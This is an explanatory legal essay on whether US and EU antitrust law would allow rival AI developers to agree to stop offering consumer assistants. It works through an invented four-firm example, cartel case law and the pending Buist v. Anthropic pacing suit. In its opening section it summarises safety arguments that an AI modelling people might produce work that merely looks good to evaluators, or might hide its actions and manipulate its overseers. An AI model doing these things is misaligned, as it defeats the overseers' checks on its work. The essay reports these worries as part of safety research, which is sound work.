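# Antitrust law and agreements among AI developers not to offer consumer assistants

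## The proposal and the rules it meets

Antitrust law, called competition law in most of the world, limits what rival companies may agree to do together. For example, two steelmakers may not agree on a price, and two supermarket chains may not divide a city between them. The main rule on such agreements in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. In the European Union, it is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both rules apply to AI developers.

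To make AI safer, some researchers would rather have the most capable systems work on technical problems and interact little with people. This would mean domain-restricted AI, which developers build or deploy only for fields such as science and engineering. The leading developers could bring this about by promising one another not to offer consumer AI assistants, which are general-purpose products, such as chatbots, that companies sell or give to the public for everyday use. Such a promise is a withdrawal agreement, and to a competition lawyer it looks a lot like a cartel.

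### Why keep AI away from people

The idea owes much to *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). The essay urged caution about advanced AI that relies on "human models", which are learned models of what people want, approve of or think, usually based on what people have said and done.

Their first worry is about checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers test the design on fake city data and like the result. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and nothing about people, the engineers' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. But if it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, so the engineers' approval is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of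 the subject, which makes a higher score a worse measure of what the student knows.

The second worry is bugs. A system that pursues the wrong goal by mistake seems less dangerous if the goal is abstract, like solving puzzles, than if it is a garbled version of what humans want. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is a goal with its sign flipped, so that the system seeks the opposite of what people value. A good psychological model of people would also make it easier for a system to hide its actions or manipulate its overseers. They also raise more speculative concerns, including that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

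Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts about avoiding human models. It is hard to tell a machine what you want if it has no model of what people want. A transit system has to serve people, for example, and even puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Systems that copy aspects of human thinking may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant said their arguments were not meant to be decisive. They asked for more research on AI without human models and did not propose that any company stop selling a product.

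Later proposals have been similar. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model that would be trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers use transparency tools to check that it is not thinking about anything else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would also serve science first, but because its designers want to avoid giving it goals and the power to act on them. Neither proposal is about which products a company may sell.

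The nearest thing to a view on products comes from a February 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, whose transcript was published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable system working on physics would be significantly easier to align (to get to do what its makers intend) than one that has to model people. He suggested that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to look inside a system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people for good reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. Even so, he saw only a small probability that systems without human models could be enough to "save the world."

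Shah was more skeptical. He argued that people who supervise an AI's reasoning will teach it about people in the process, so a ban on human models would rule out a kind of oversight that he thought could make AI much safer. But he favored pushing AI toward tasks like physics and engineering and away from ones like sales and marketing. He also argued that how much a system models people depends more on the task it performs than on the source of its training feedback.

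If Shah is right about that, then what companies choose to sell matters for safety, and a withdrawal agreement has some logic behind it. But a developer could keep its promise, sell only engineering software, and still train its models on text that people wrote. By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, those models would still contain a lot of information about humans. The agreement would reliably end only the daily conversations between millions of people and the system. That may well be worth something, but the 2019 essay argues for a different measure.

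### Why no firm would do it alone

A reader of the 2021 transcript asked in the comments why companies that compete for profit would use any of these methods instead of whatever gives the best results fastest and cheapest. Shah replied that he had not brought up those incentives because he and Garrabrant both knew about them and probably agreed on their strength.

An example shows how strong they could be. All its figures, including those in the table, are invented. Four developers, A, B, C and D, and one smaller outsider sell consumer assistants in the United States. Americans hold 100 million subscriptions and spend $20 billion a year on them, an average of $200 per subscription. In the "model agreement", A, B, C and D promise one another that for five years they will offer no consumer assistant and will sell only scientific and engineering systems. The outsider does not join the agreement.

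| Firm | US consumer-assistant sales per year | Share of US market | Worldwide group turnover | US consumer-assistant sales if A alone quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 billion | 40% | $50 billion | $0 |
| B | $5 billion | 25% | $30 billion | $8.3 billion |
| C | $4 billion | 20% | $400 billion | $6.7 billion |
| D | $2 billion | 10% | $20 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Outsider | $1 billion | 5% | not specified | $1.7 billion |

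Turnover means the corporate group's total worldwide sales across all lines of business. The last column assumes that A's customers move to the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' size. A gives up $8 billion a year, B becomes the market leader, and the public spends as much on assistants as before. Safety gains almost nothing unless A's assistant was the most dangerous one.

If all four leave together, $19 billion of the $20 billion market closes, and none of the four loses customers to another. But the outsider, which starts with 5 percent of the market, would have no established competitor, so the agreement works only if the outsider cannot grow quickly and newcomers stay away. The sacrifice is also very uneven, since US consumer assistants bring in 16 percent of A's turnover and 1 percent of C's. This could raise the suspicion that C had reasons besides safety for wanting the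 market to close.

Researchers and companies have already made this argument about pacing agreements, in which rival developers agree to slow or pause improvements in what their AI can do. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, conceding that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. He also cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

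The reasoning about pausing also applies to withdrawal, with some changes. A withdrawal is easier to police than a pause, because a firm can train a model out of sight in a data center but can't easily sell a chatbot to consumers without being noticed. It is also much more painful to join, because a withdrawing firm loses its revenue on the first day, while a pausing firm can go on selling its existing products. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to insist on a promise from the others before withdrawing. Joint promises about pacing became a current issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to do so (Buist v. Anthropic), according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

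### The rules in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, since most contracts restrain someone, so American courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main ways courts decide what is unreasonable, with AI developers in mind.

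Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without considering their purpose or effects, so firms cannot defend themselves by showing that they meant well or that customers were not harmed. Courts reserve this treatment mostly for horizontal agreements, which are made between competitors rather than, say, between a manufacturer and its distributor. The best-known example is price fixing. Others are market allocation, where competitors divide up customers, territories or products, and output restriction, where they limit how much they produce or sell, which can include agreeing to sell nothing.

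US courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason. The court looks at the facts of the industry and weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This test is awkward for AI developers because a safer world is a benefit, but not obviously a benefit to competition.

The outcome for the four firms in the model agreement depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, proof that they made the agreement is most of the case against them. Under the rule of reason, they can at least try to justify it. On its face, the promise resembles an output restriction with the output set at zero. It also somewhat resembles market allocation, although in an ordinary allocation some firm keeps each part of the market, and here all four give up the same part.

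In Europe, Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, call it the counterpart of Section 1 and stress that EU competition law can apply to a foreign company that has activities or customers in the EU or otherwise affects EU trade. It may therefore also apply to a promise that four American firms make in California. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which is why the table includes C's $400 billion.

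The closest European equivalent of the per se rule is the restriction by object, an agreement so harmful by nature that the authorities need not prove its effects. For any other agreement, they must show that it harms competition or is likely to. Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose efficiencies make up for the harm they do to competition, and companies can in principle invoke it even for a restriction by object. American courts, however, do not consider this defense when they apply the per se rule.

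### What lawyers have written so far

Nobody seems to have analyzed how these rules apply to a withdrawal agreement. Five searches as of early December 2026 (two of the web, two of the news and one of a preprint archive) found no legal analysis of one, although one search was specifically for agreements not to offer consumer chatbots. The searches also found no real agreement of this kind, but they were for legal writing, so they are weak evidence about whether companies have signed one.

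The published debate is about forms of cooperation other than agreements not to offer consumer assistants. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists forms ranging from joint safety testing and sharing incident reports to pausing development, but does not include leaving a market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), polled a panel of antitrust experts in November 2026 about "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities."

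Three pieces of writing come closer. One is a remark in Felstead's 2025 paper, which imagines two leading labs agreeing that one will take business customers and the other consumers. He expects them to face antitrust trouble. But one of the labs in his example still serves consumers, whereas the model agreement leaves consumers only the outsider.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an "Assist Clause" in its charter. The clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI as capable as people at most valuable work before OpenAI does. Hua and Belfield point out that this could require a company to effectively shut down or fundamentally change its business. However, the clause is one company's conditional pledge, and no rival is party to it yet. Felstead also notes that the charter never defines what would trigger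 it.

The closest legal argument is in O'Keefe's (2021) *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, which considers a professional code of ethics that forbids engineers to build unsafe AI. He accepts that agreements among competitors not to make certain products are usually illegal per se. But he cautiously argues that courts could review a code from a proper professional body under the rule of reason, though he does not claim it would survive that review. Part of his argument, which is important here, is that a classic output restriction lets firms charge more by selling less, whereas firms that refuse to make a product at all have nothing to charge for, so the refusal does not fix prices to their benefit.

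A, B, C and D could say the same of their assistants. They would be in a weaker position than O'Keefe's engineers, because they are companies acting without a professional body and would be giving up a whole category of product, safe assistants as well as unsafe ones. They would also be in a weaker position than firms that agree to a pause, because a pause withholds a better model that does not exist yet, while the model agreement would take away a service that about 95 million subscribers already pay for, assuming the outsider's customers pay the average price.

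## Whether the firms have made an agreement

Section 1 covers only concerted action, which means that two or more separate firms must have acted together. A developer that decides on its own to stop selling its assistant does not violate Section 1. If A, B, C and D all left in the same month, Section 1 would apply only if they had agreed to leave, even though subscribers would lose the same service either way. A court would therefore examine how the four came to leave before considering their reasons or the harm to the public.

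An agreement can be informal. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which firms can make without signing anything. The American Antitrust Institute noted in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) that cartels can often reach agreements by signaling or sharing information, and that "a handshake or a wink" is enough. Much of the law on this question is therefore about distinguishing unspoken agreements from coincidence.

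### Leaving alone

The leading case on unilateral choice is *United States v. Colgate* (1919). The government prosecuted the soap maker for refusing to supply shops that sold below the prices it had set. The Supreme Court held that a company that is not trying to create or keep a monopoly may choose whom it deals with, and may announce in advance when it will refuse. The case concerned shops, not rivals, but the principle also helps a developer acting alone, which may close its assistant, say so beforehand and publish its reasons.

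At least one AI company has withdrawn a consumer chatbot from some of its users. Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, with a daily time limit until then. The company was facing lawsuits from parents, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots. It continued to serve adults and offered teenagers other features, such as making videos. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped the decision would set a standard for the industry. That statement is not an agreement, and a rival that followed for its own reasons would not have made one either.

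Character.AI gave up a small part of its audience, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a developer would give up $8 billion a year. But the lawsuits gave it a reason to leave that did not depend on what any rival did, and that kind of reason is the best evidence that a firm decided unilaterally.

A company can also take its rivals into account and still decide alone. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public, non-binding safety commitments. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous research on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy depends on competitors' progress, but Anthropic can judge that for itself and the policy requires nothing of them, so it is hard to call this an agreement.

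### Leaving one after another

Firms in a market with few sellers watch each other closely, and American law allows this. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described how such firms can end up charging high prices together just by recognizing that they depend on one another. The Court called this process, which lawyers know as conscious parallelism, "not in itself unlawful."

The classic case is *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). A movie theater in suburban Baltimore asked the big film distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. They had similar reasons, since a downtown theater would draw a much larger audience and downtown theaters did not want to share a film's first run. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand because competitors facing the same facts can reach the same decision separately.

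*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) is closer to the model agreement because it involved firms that did not offer a service. Telephone and internet subscribers claimed that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the subscribers could obtain any internal documents. It reasoned that companies used to having a region to themselves might each prefer to stay there and expect their neighbors to do the same. Since then, a complaint has had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough.

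A developer could argue from these cases that watching a rival quit is no worse than watching a rival's prices. The argument has some force for a pause but is weaker for a withdrawal, because each departure increases the sales that the remaining firms would give up by leaving. Suppose, using the invented figures from the model agreement, that A leaves first, then B, C and D, and that each firm's customers move to the remaining firms in proportion to their size. A gives up $8 billion in annual sales, B $8.3 billion and C $11.4 billion. D, which began with $2 billion, gives up $13.3 billion.

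Each developer that stops offering a consumer assistant makes staying in the market more profitable for those that remain. By contrast, a firm that matches a rival's price rise may well earn more by doing so. Courts look for evidence beyond parallel conduct, which lawyers call "plus factors". One of the most important is conduct that would be against a firm's own interest unless its rivals did the same, and four exits in a row would look like this kind of conduct.

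D might have an innocent reason for leaving. If it believes that consumer assistants are dangerous, its exit matters far more when it serves two thirds of the market than when it served a tenth. Or something outside may have changed for every developer at once, such as a court decision that made them liable for what their assistants tell people. To persuade a judge, D would want to produce its own risk studies and board minutes, ideally from before the others left, and to have had no private conversations with A, B or C about leaving. Without such records, the profit figures would count heavily against it.

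### Invitations and answers

Firms can also form an agreement without talking to each other privately. In 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas theater chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as addressees. He demanded that they stop supplying films to later-run theaters that charged less than 25 cents for an evening ticket or showed double features. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct testimony that they had discussed the demand with each other, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). Each distributor knew that the others had received the letter, and each would have risked losing business by complying alone.

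Both facts would probably be present if one developer publicly asked three others to leave the consumer market and they left. The safety case for acting together is that a developer that leaves alone just loses its customers to the others. This is therefore also a plaintiff's best argument that the firms did act together.

A later case involved a partial withdrawal. In the early 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers to stop selling warehouse clubs the same toys it stocked. Each maker was willing to hold back only if it could be sure its competitors would too, because it did not want to lose the clubs' business to them. Toys "R" Us relayed assurances among the makers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, found an agreement among the toy makers, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2000, relying on *Interstate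 Circuit*.

If a firm invites its rivals to collude and none accepts, there is no agreement and no breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But the FTC can act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", and it has done so against companies whose invitations were not accepted. One was Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts and had a single competitor, News America Marketing. On a 2004 call with investors, Valassis's chief executive explained how the company would stop fighting for market share and raise its prices, and warned that the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing its customers. The FTC treated this as an offer to News America, and Valassis settled in 2006.

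Such cases nearly always end in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the theory. Customers cannot sue under Section 5. Still, making its offer on an open call, in the ordinary course of informing investors, did not protect Valassis.

AI developers have already made statements with a similar structure. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 essay on AI that improves itself that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was addressing the public and governments as well as its rivals, and it named no date or product. An FTC lawyer would have a stronger case if A announced that it would close its assistant on June 30 provided that B, C and D closed theirs.

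### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". The last term includes some conduct that American lawyers might struggle to call an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice defined it in 1972, in a case about dye makers that had raised their prices at almost the same time. Companies engage in a concerted practice when, without concluding an agreement, they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Each company must decide for itself how to act in the market. It may adapt intelligently to its competitors' conduct, but it may not use contact with them to remove uncertainty about what they will do next.

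In 2009 the court held that a single meeting could be enough to show coordination, in a case about five Dutch mobile phone operators whose representatives had met once and discussed the commissions they paid to dealers. It also confirmed that if a company takes part in such a contact and stays active in the market, the authorities may presume that it used what it learned, unless it proves otherwise. The presumption fits a withdrawal a little awkwardly, because the company leaves the market. But the authorities would hardly need it, because the withdrawal itself would be the conduct they were looking for.

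European law allows some parallel behavior. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. It also found that pulp producers had not broken the law merely by announcing prices to their customers in advance.

The European Commission took a stricter view of public announcements in a container-shipping case it closed in July 2016. Fourteen shipping lines had been announcing planned price increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks ahead. The announcements gave the increase per container and its date, but not the full price. The Commission was concerned that they were of little use to customers but let each line see whether the others would follow before it committed itself to raising prices. The lines denied any wrongdoing but offered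 commitments, which the Commission made binding for three years. They promised to stop announcing increases without full prices, to state the main components of any price they published, to be bound by that price as a maximum, and to publish it no more than 31 days before it took effect.

The Commission did not find an infringement, so the case indicates what worries it but is not a precedent on what is illegal. It was concerned about announcements that were useful mainly to competitors, and this concern applies easily to a withdrawal. A developer closing its assistant has to tell subscribers when, so that they can save their data and find a replacement. They learn nothing useful from a statement that it will close the assistant if three other companies close theirs.

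### Five ways to withdraw

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who work on AI governance, sets out the most detailed scheme for joint restraint by AI developers. Under this scheme, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger, and work resumes when the models meet predetermined safety thresholds.

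Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests, or be required by law to pause.

Felstead sees little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing, because there is no agreement. Of the three private versions, he considers a formal pact the riskiest, and he finds the common auditor "more defensible" than a pact.

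A firm can withdraw in the same ways, or in two others that fall between acting alone and signing an agreement. It can copy a rival's exit, or publicly promise to leave if rivals do. The grades in this table are rough and extend Felstead's reasoning to withdrawal. They cover only the risk that a court or regulator would find an agreement (or, in Europe, a concerted practice), not whether it would rule the conduct unlawful.

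| Form of withdrawal | Likely evidence of coordination | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm leaves alone | None | Very low | Very low |
| Each firm leaves after watching the others | The timing, and the profits each gave up | Low to moderate | Low to moderate, and high after any private contact |
| One firm publicly pledges to leave if rivals do | The pledge, then the rivals' replies and exits | Moderate at first, high once rivals accept | Moderate at first, high once rivals accept |
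| Each firm signs a separate contract with a common auditor | The contracts and the auditor's notices | High, unless each firm stays free to ignore the auditor | High, unless each firm stays free to ignore the auditor |
| All four sign a pact | The pact | Near certain | Near certain |

The auditor needs the most explanation, because four separate contracts look at first like four separate decisions. A recent ruling gives that view some support. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued because competing hotels used the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* explains that the software relied largely on public data and that the hotels did not have to follow its recommendations. The court refused to hold that rivals invite antitrust scrutiny just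 by choosing the same supplier, even if prices then rise.

An auditor for the model agreement would have to do more than that software did. If it could only recommend that A close its assistant, none of the four firms would have any assurance that the others would close theirs. If each contract requires the firm to close its assistant once the other three have signed, the contracts depend on one another and amount to a single agreement among A, B, C and D. The auditor then does what Toys "R" Us did with the toy makers. Felstead writes that in the pausing scheme "one firm's evaluation failure suppresses another firm's output", and under a withdrawal agreement one firm's signature would have that effect.

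The information that passes through the auditor is a further risk. Daniel Gladd, an acting deputy assistant attorney general at the Justice Department, has said that the concern with pricing algorithms was that competitors were sharing non-public information instead of making independent decisions. He pointed to the department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement allows the software but restricts the use of competitors' non-public data and the detailed reporting of results back to competitors. An auditor that privately told B when A planned to shut down would similarly be passing non-public information between competitors. It would be safer for the auditor to publish its safety findings about each assistant to everyone at once and let each developer decide for itself, but the developers would then be committing to little.

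Felstead's most important point is that, in any binding form of pause, the features that make the pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. These features are commitment, notice to the other firms, verification and consequences for cheating. A developer's lawyers will want to keep them out of the documents, even though its safety staff will want them included.

The conflict is slightly milder for a withdrawal, because it is easy to monitor and the four could leave verification out of their contract. But they would still need to deter one another from returning. Suppose that the other three have left and C comes back in the second year. If the old subscribers returned and divided themselves between C and the outsider in proportion to the two firms' original sizes, C would sell $16 billion a year, four times what it sells now. A would be foolish to give up $8 billion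 for five years without a penalty to stop that, and the penalty clause would be the clearest evidence of an agreement.

If the developers published their pact, a plaintiff would not have to prove that they had agreed. Publication would be some evidence of their good faith, since, as the American Antitrust Institute observes, no sensible wrongdoer puts an anticompetitive deal in a public written contract when a secret one would do.

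### Buist v. Anthropic

A pending case may show how far a public conversation among rivals can prove an agreement. On September 18, 2026, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are in Florida and California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. The products are consumer AI assistants, but the plaintiffs allege a pacing agreement, in which the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them. The plaintiffs say this lowers the value of a subscription.

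The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July 2026, when senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement called on government to support a global effort to slow down automated AI research. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on September 12. That day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and acknowledging that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly the same day, agreeing with him.

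Two more statements followed, which *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) calls the spine of the case. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's remark about a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

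The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. Their complaint relies on press reports and public statements by named executives. It contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may jointly ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

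This legal theory follows *Interstate Circuit*, with essays and social media posts in place of a letter. It is a good deal stronger than the complaint in *Twombly* because the plaintiffs can point to an explicit call for joint action, quick replies from the companies it was aimed at, and weeks of earlier contact between three of them. If the judge reads those facts generously, they may well be enough for the plaintiffs to survive a motion to dismiss and obtain the companies' internal messages in discovery.

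But the replies are vague about what anyone accepted. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which is a request to government. He also refused to wait for an exemption before beginning "the work of providing this confidence", but that work could as easily be shared safety tests as slower development. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* changed their contracts after the letter came, whereas an executive who praises an essay has not yet changed anything. The statements also leave open how much slower the companies would go, for how long, and who would check. Here Felstead's point counts against finding an agreement, because an arrangement with no commitment or verification is harder to prove.

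The waiver argument also has a flaw. Amodei's remark shows that he thought some joint discussions would be legally risky, but it does not show that he had already had them. Lawyers would advise a company to ask for permission first, and if courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would stop making them. Altman's statement is more damaging, but only if the work he wanted to begin was a slowdown.

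The case for an agreement is weakest for SpaceXAI. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) makes this point and adds that it will be hard to show that consumers lost anything measurable within days of the alleged pact. ChatGPT wrote this commentary, so it has no authority as legal analysis, but its point about SpaceXAI fits the reporting. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in the earlier work, while the evidence against SpaceXAI seems to be mostly Musk's public reply.

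A withdrawal would remove most of these uncertainties, because "stop selling chatbots to the public" is less ambiguous than "slow down." If Amodei had called for the industry to close its consumer assistants, and the other three had agreed and done so, the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have the matching conduct they now lack.

Most news coverage of the case dates from the days after the filing, when none of the four companies had commented. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The companies will probably move to dismiss under *Twombly*. The judge would then have to decide whether a public call for joint restraint, followed by public approval from the rivals it was aimed at, makes an agreement plausible. That decision would be the closest thing to a direct answer for developers considering a conditional public pledge to leave the consumer market.

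## Whether a US court would condemn the agreement automatically

Once a plaintiff has proved that A, B, C and D agreed to leave the consumer market, the judge must choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. Under the per se rule, the jury would not consider whether chatbots are dangerous.

Judges reserve the per se rule for restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", a phrase the Supreme Court has used since 1979. They call such restraints "naked", meaning that the firms' only purpose was to stifle competition. A, B, C and D would reply that their purpose was safety. But courts usually look for a joint project that gives customers more or better products and that the promise helps to carry out, and a good motive does not make up for the lack of one.

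### Dividing a market

The promise might be a market allocation, since it limits which customers the firms may serve. The leading case is *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972). Topco was a cooperative through which about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains bought groceries under shared brand names, and each chain could sell those brands only in its own territory. The chains averaged about 6 percent of sales in their areas, and the trial judge found that the territories helped them compete with the national chains. The U.S. Supreme Court still condemned the territories under the per se rule. It also struck down Topco's limits on selling at wholesale, partly because they controlled which customers a member could serve.

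In *Topco* the Court refused to let private firms give up competition in one part of the economy to increase it in another. Developers who agreed to compete less in chatbots because they thought the public would gain more from competition in scientific AI would be making that kind of trade. The Court said that judges are badly placed to weigh the loss against the gain, and that the decision belongs to Congress. Justice Blackmun accepted the result reluctantly. He expected it to help the biggest chains get bigger, but thought the per se rule was too well established to oppose.

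The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990) is closer to the model agreement because one of the firms left a market where it had been competing. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) were the two main sellers of courses for the Georgia bar exam. In 1980 HBJ agreed to stop competing in Georgia, and BRG agreed to stay out of HBJ's markets elsewhere. For each student BRG enrolled, HBJ received $100 and 40 percent of revenue above $350. The price of BRG's course rose at once from $150 to more than $400. The lower courts found no market allocation because the firms had not divided the market where both had competed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that reserving a separate market for each firm is just as illegal as dividing a shared one.

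In both cases, one of the parties kept each market, whereas the four AI firms would not reserve any market for one another. The outsider would be left with the consumer market, but it has promised nothing in return. A judge could still stretch the label to cover the agreement, though it fits poorly.

A small change to the agreement would make the label fit. The four firms might pay the outsider to take over their subscribers, and the outsider might promise to stay out of scientific AI. That would be the same kind of deal as in *Palmer*, which involved bar courses. A referral fee for each subscriber would look worse, because A would profit from the market it had left. The label would also fit an agreement that A will sell only to drug companies and B only to chip designers. Each of these terms might appeal to someone planning an orderly withdrawal, because subscribers need somewhere to go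 and A is giving up $8 billion a year.

### A quota of zero

The agreement fits much better as an output restriction. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a restriction in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had limited televised football since 1951 because it feared that fans would stop buying tickets. Its plan for 1982 to 1985 allowed each college to appear on television no more than six times in two years. When a group of football colleges negotiated a better deal with NBC, the NCAA threatened to punish any college that took part, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued it.

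The Supreme Court described the plan as an agreement among competitors that capped the number of games for sale, and said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. The promise by A, B, C and D also sets a cap, of zero. Football fans could still watch some games, whereas the four firms' subscribers would have only the outsider's assistant. The model agreement also confines the firms to scientific and engineering systems, so it sets a cap of zero on office assistants and customer-service bots too.

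The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason to the football plan, because competing colleges must cooperate to sell football. They have to agree on rules such as the size of the field and the number of players. The association still lost, because its plan had raised prices and reduced the number of televised games.

That exception is little use to the four firms, because consumer assistants already exist without an agreement and would mostly disappear under one. The firms could argue that they are jointly creating a different product, an AI that is safer because it never deals with the public. But A can sell an engineering system that never talks to the public whatever B does, and A's buyers will get the same system either way. In college football, by contrast, a college that stopped paying players while its rivals went on paying them would soon lose games, which is why the Court accepted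 that the sport needs common rules. A cannot make the world safer alone, but a safer world is not what its customers buy from it.

The firms would probably also argue that frontier AI is too new for a rule based on experience. Felstead cites the football case for the idea that courts may decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. But the Court said that its decision did not rest on inexperience. In a footnote, it agreed that judges should be slow to extend per se rules to unfamiliar arrangements, but added that competitors' limits on price and output are generally harmful enough to condemn without studying the industry. It also gave no weight to the association's nonprofit status and said that good motives do not save an anticompetitive practice.

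Felstead, writing about pacing agreements, thinks a formal pact to pause AI development risks per se condemnation as a naked output restriction. He sees some merit in the argument that courts might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a safety test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The case against a withdrawal agreement looks stronger, because the model agreement has no such trigger and would remove an assistant from sale even if it had passed every test.

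The best reply is O'Keefe's point that firms cannot profit from a product they do not sell. In the invented figures, if the four firms cut their subscriptions from 95 million to 76 million and the price rose from $200 to $260, they would take in about $19.8 billion instead of $19 billion and have fewer customers to serve. If they cut subscriptions to zero, they would take in nothing. O'Keefe therefore reads the rule against fixing the "level of output" as a rule about levels above zero.

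This argument has some merit, because it explains why companies do not usually form cartels to abolish their own products. But subscribers lose whether or not the firms gain. If the average subscriber would have paid up to $250 a year for an assistant that cost $200, those who go without lose an average of $50 of value a year. That comes to $4.75 billion a year if the outsider can take on none of the 95 million. The outsider could also charge its own customers more.

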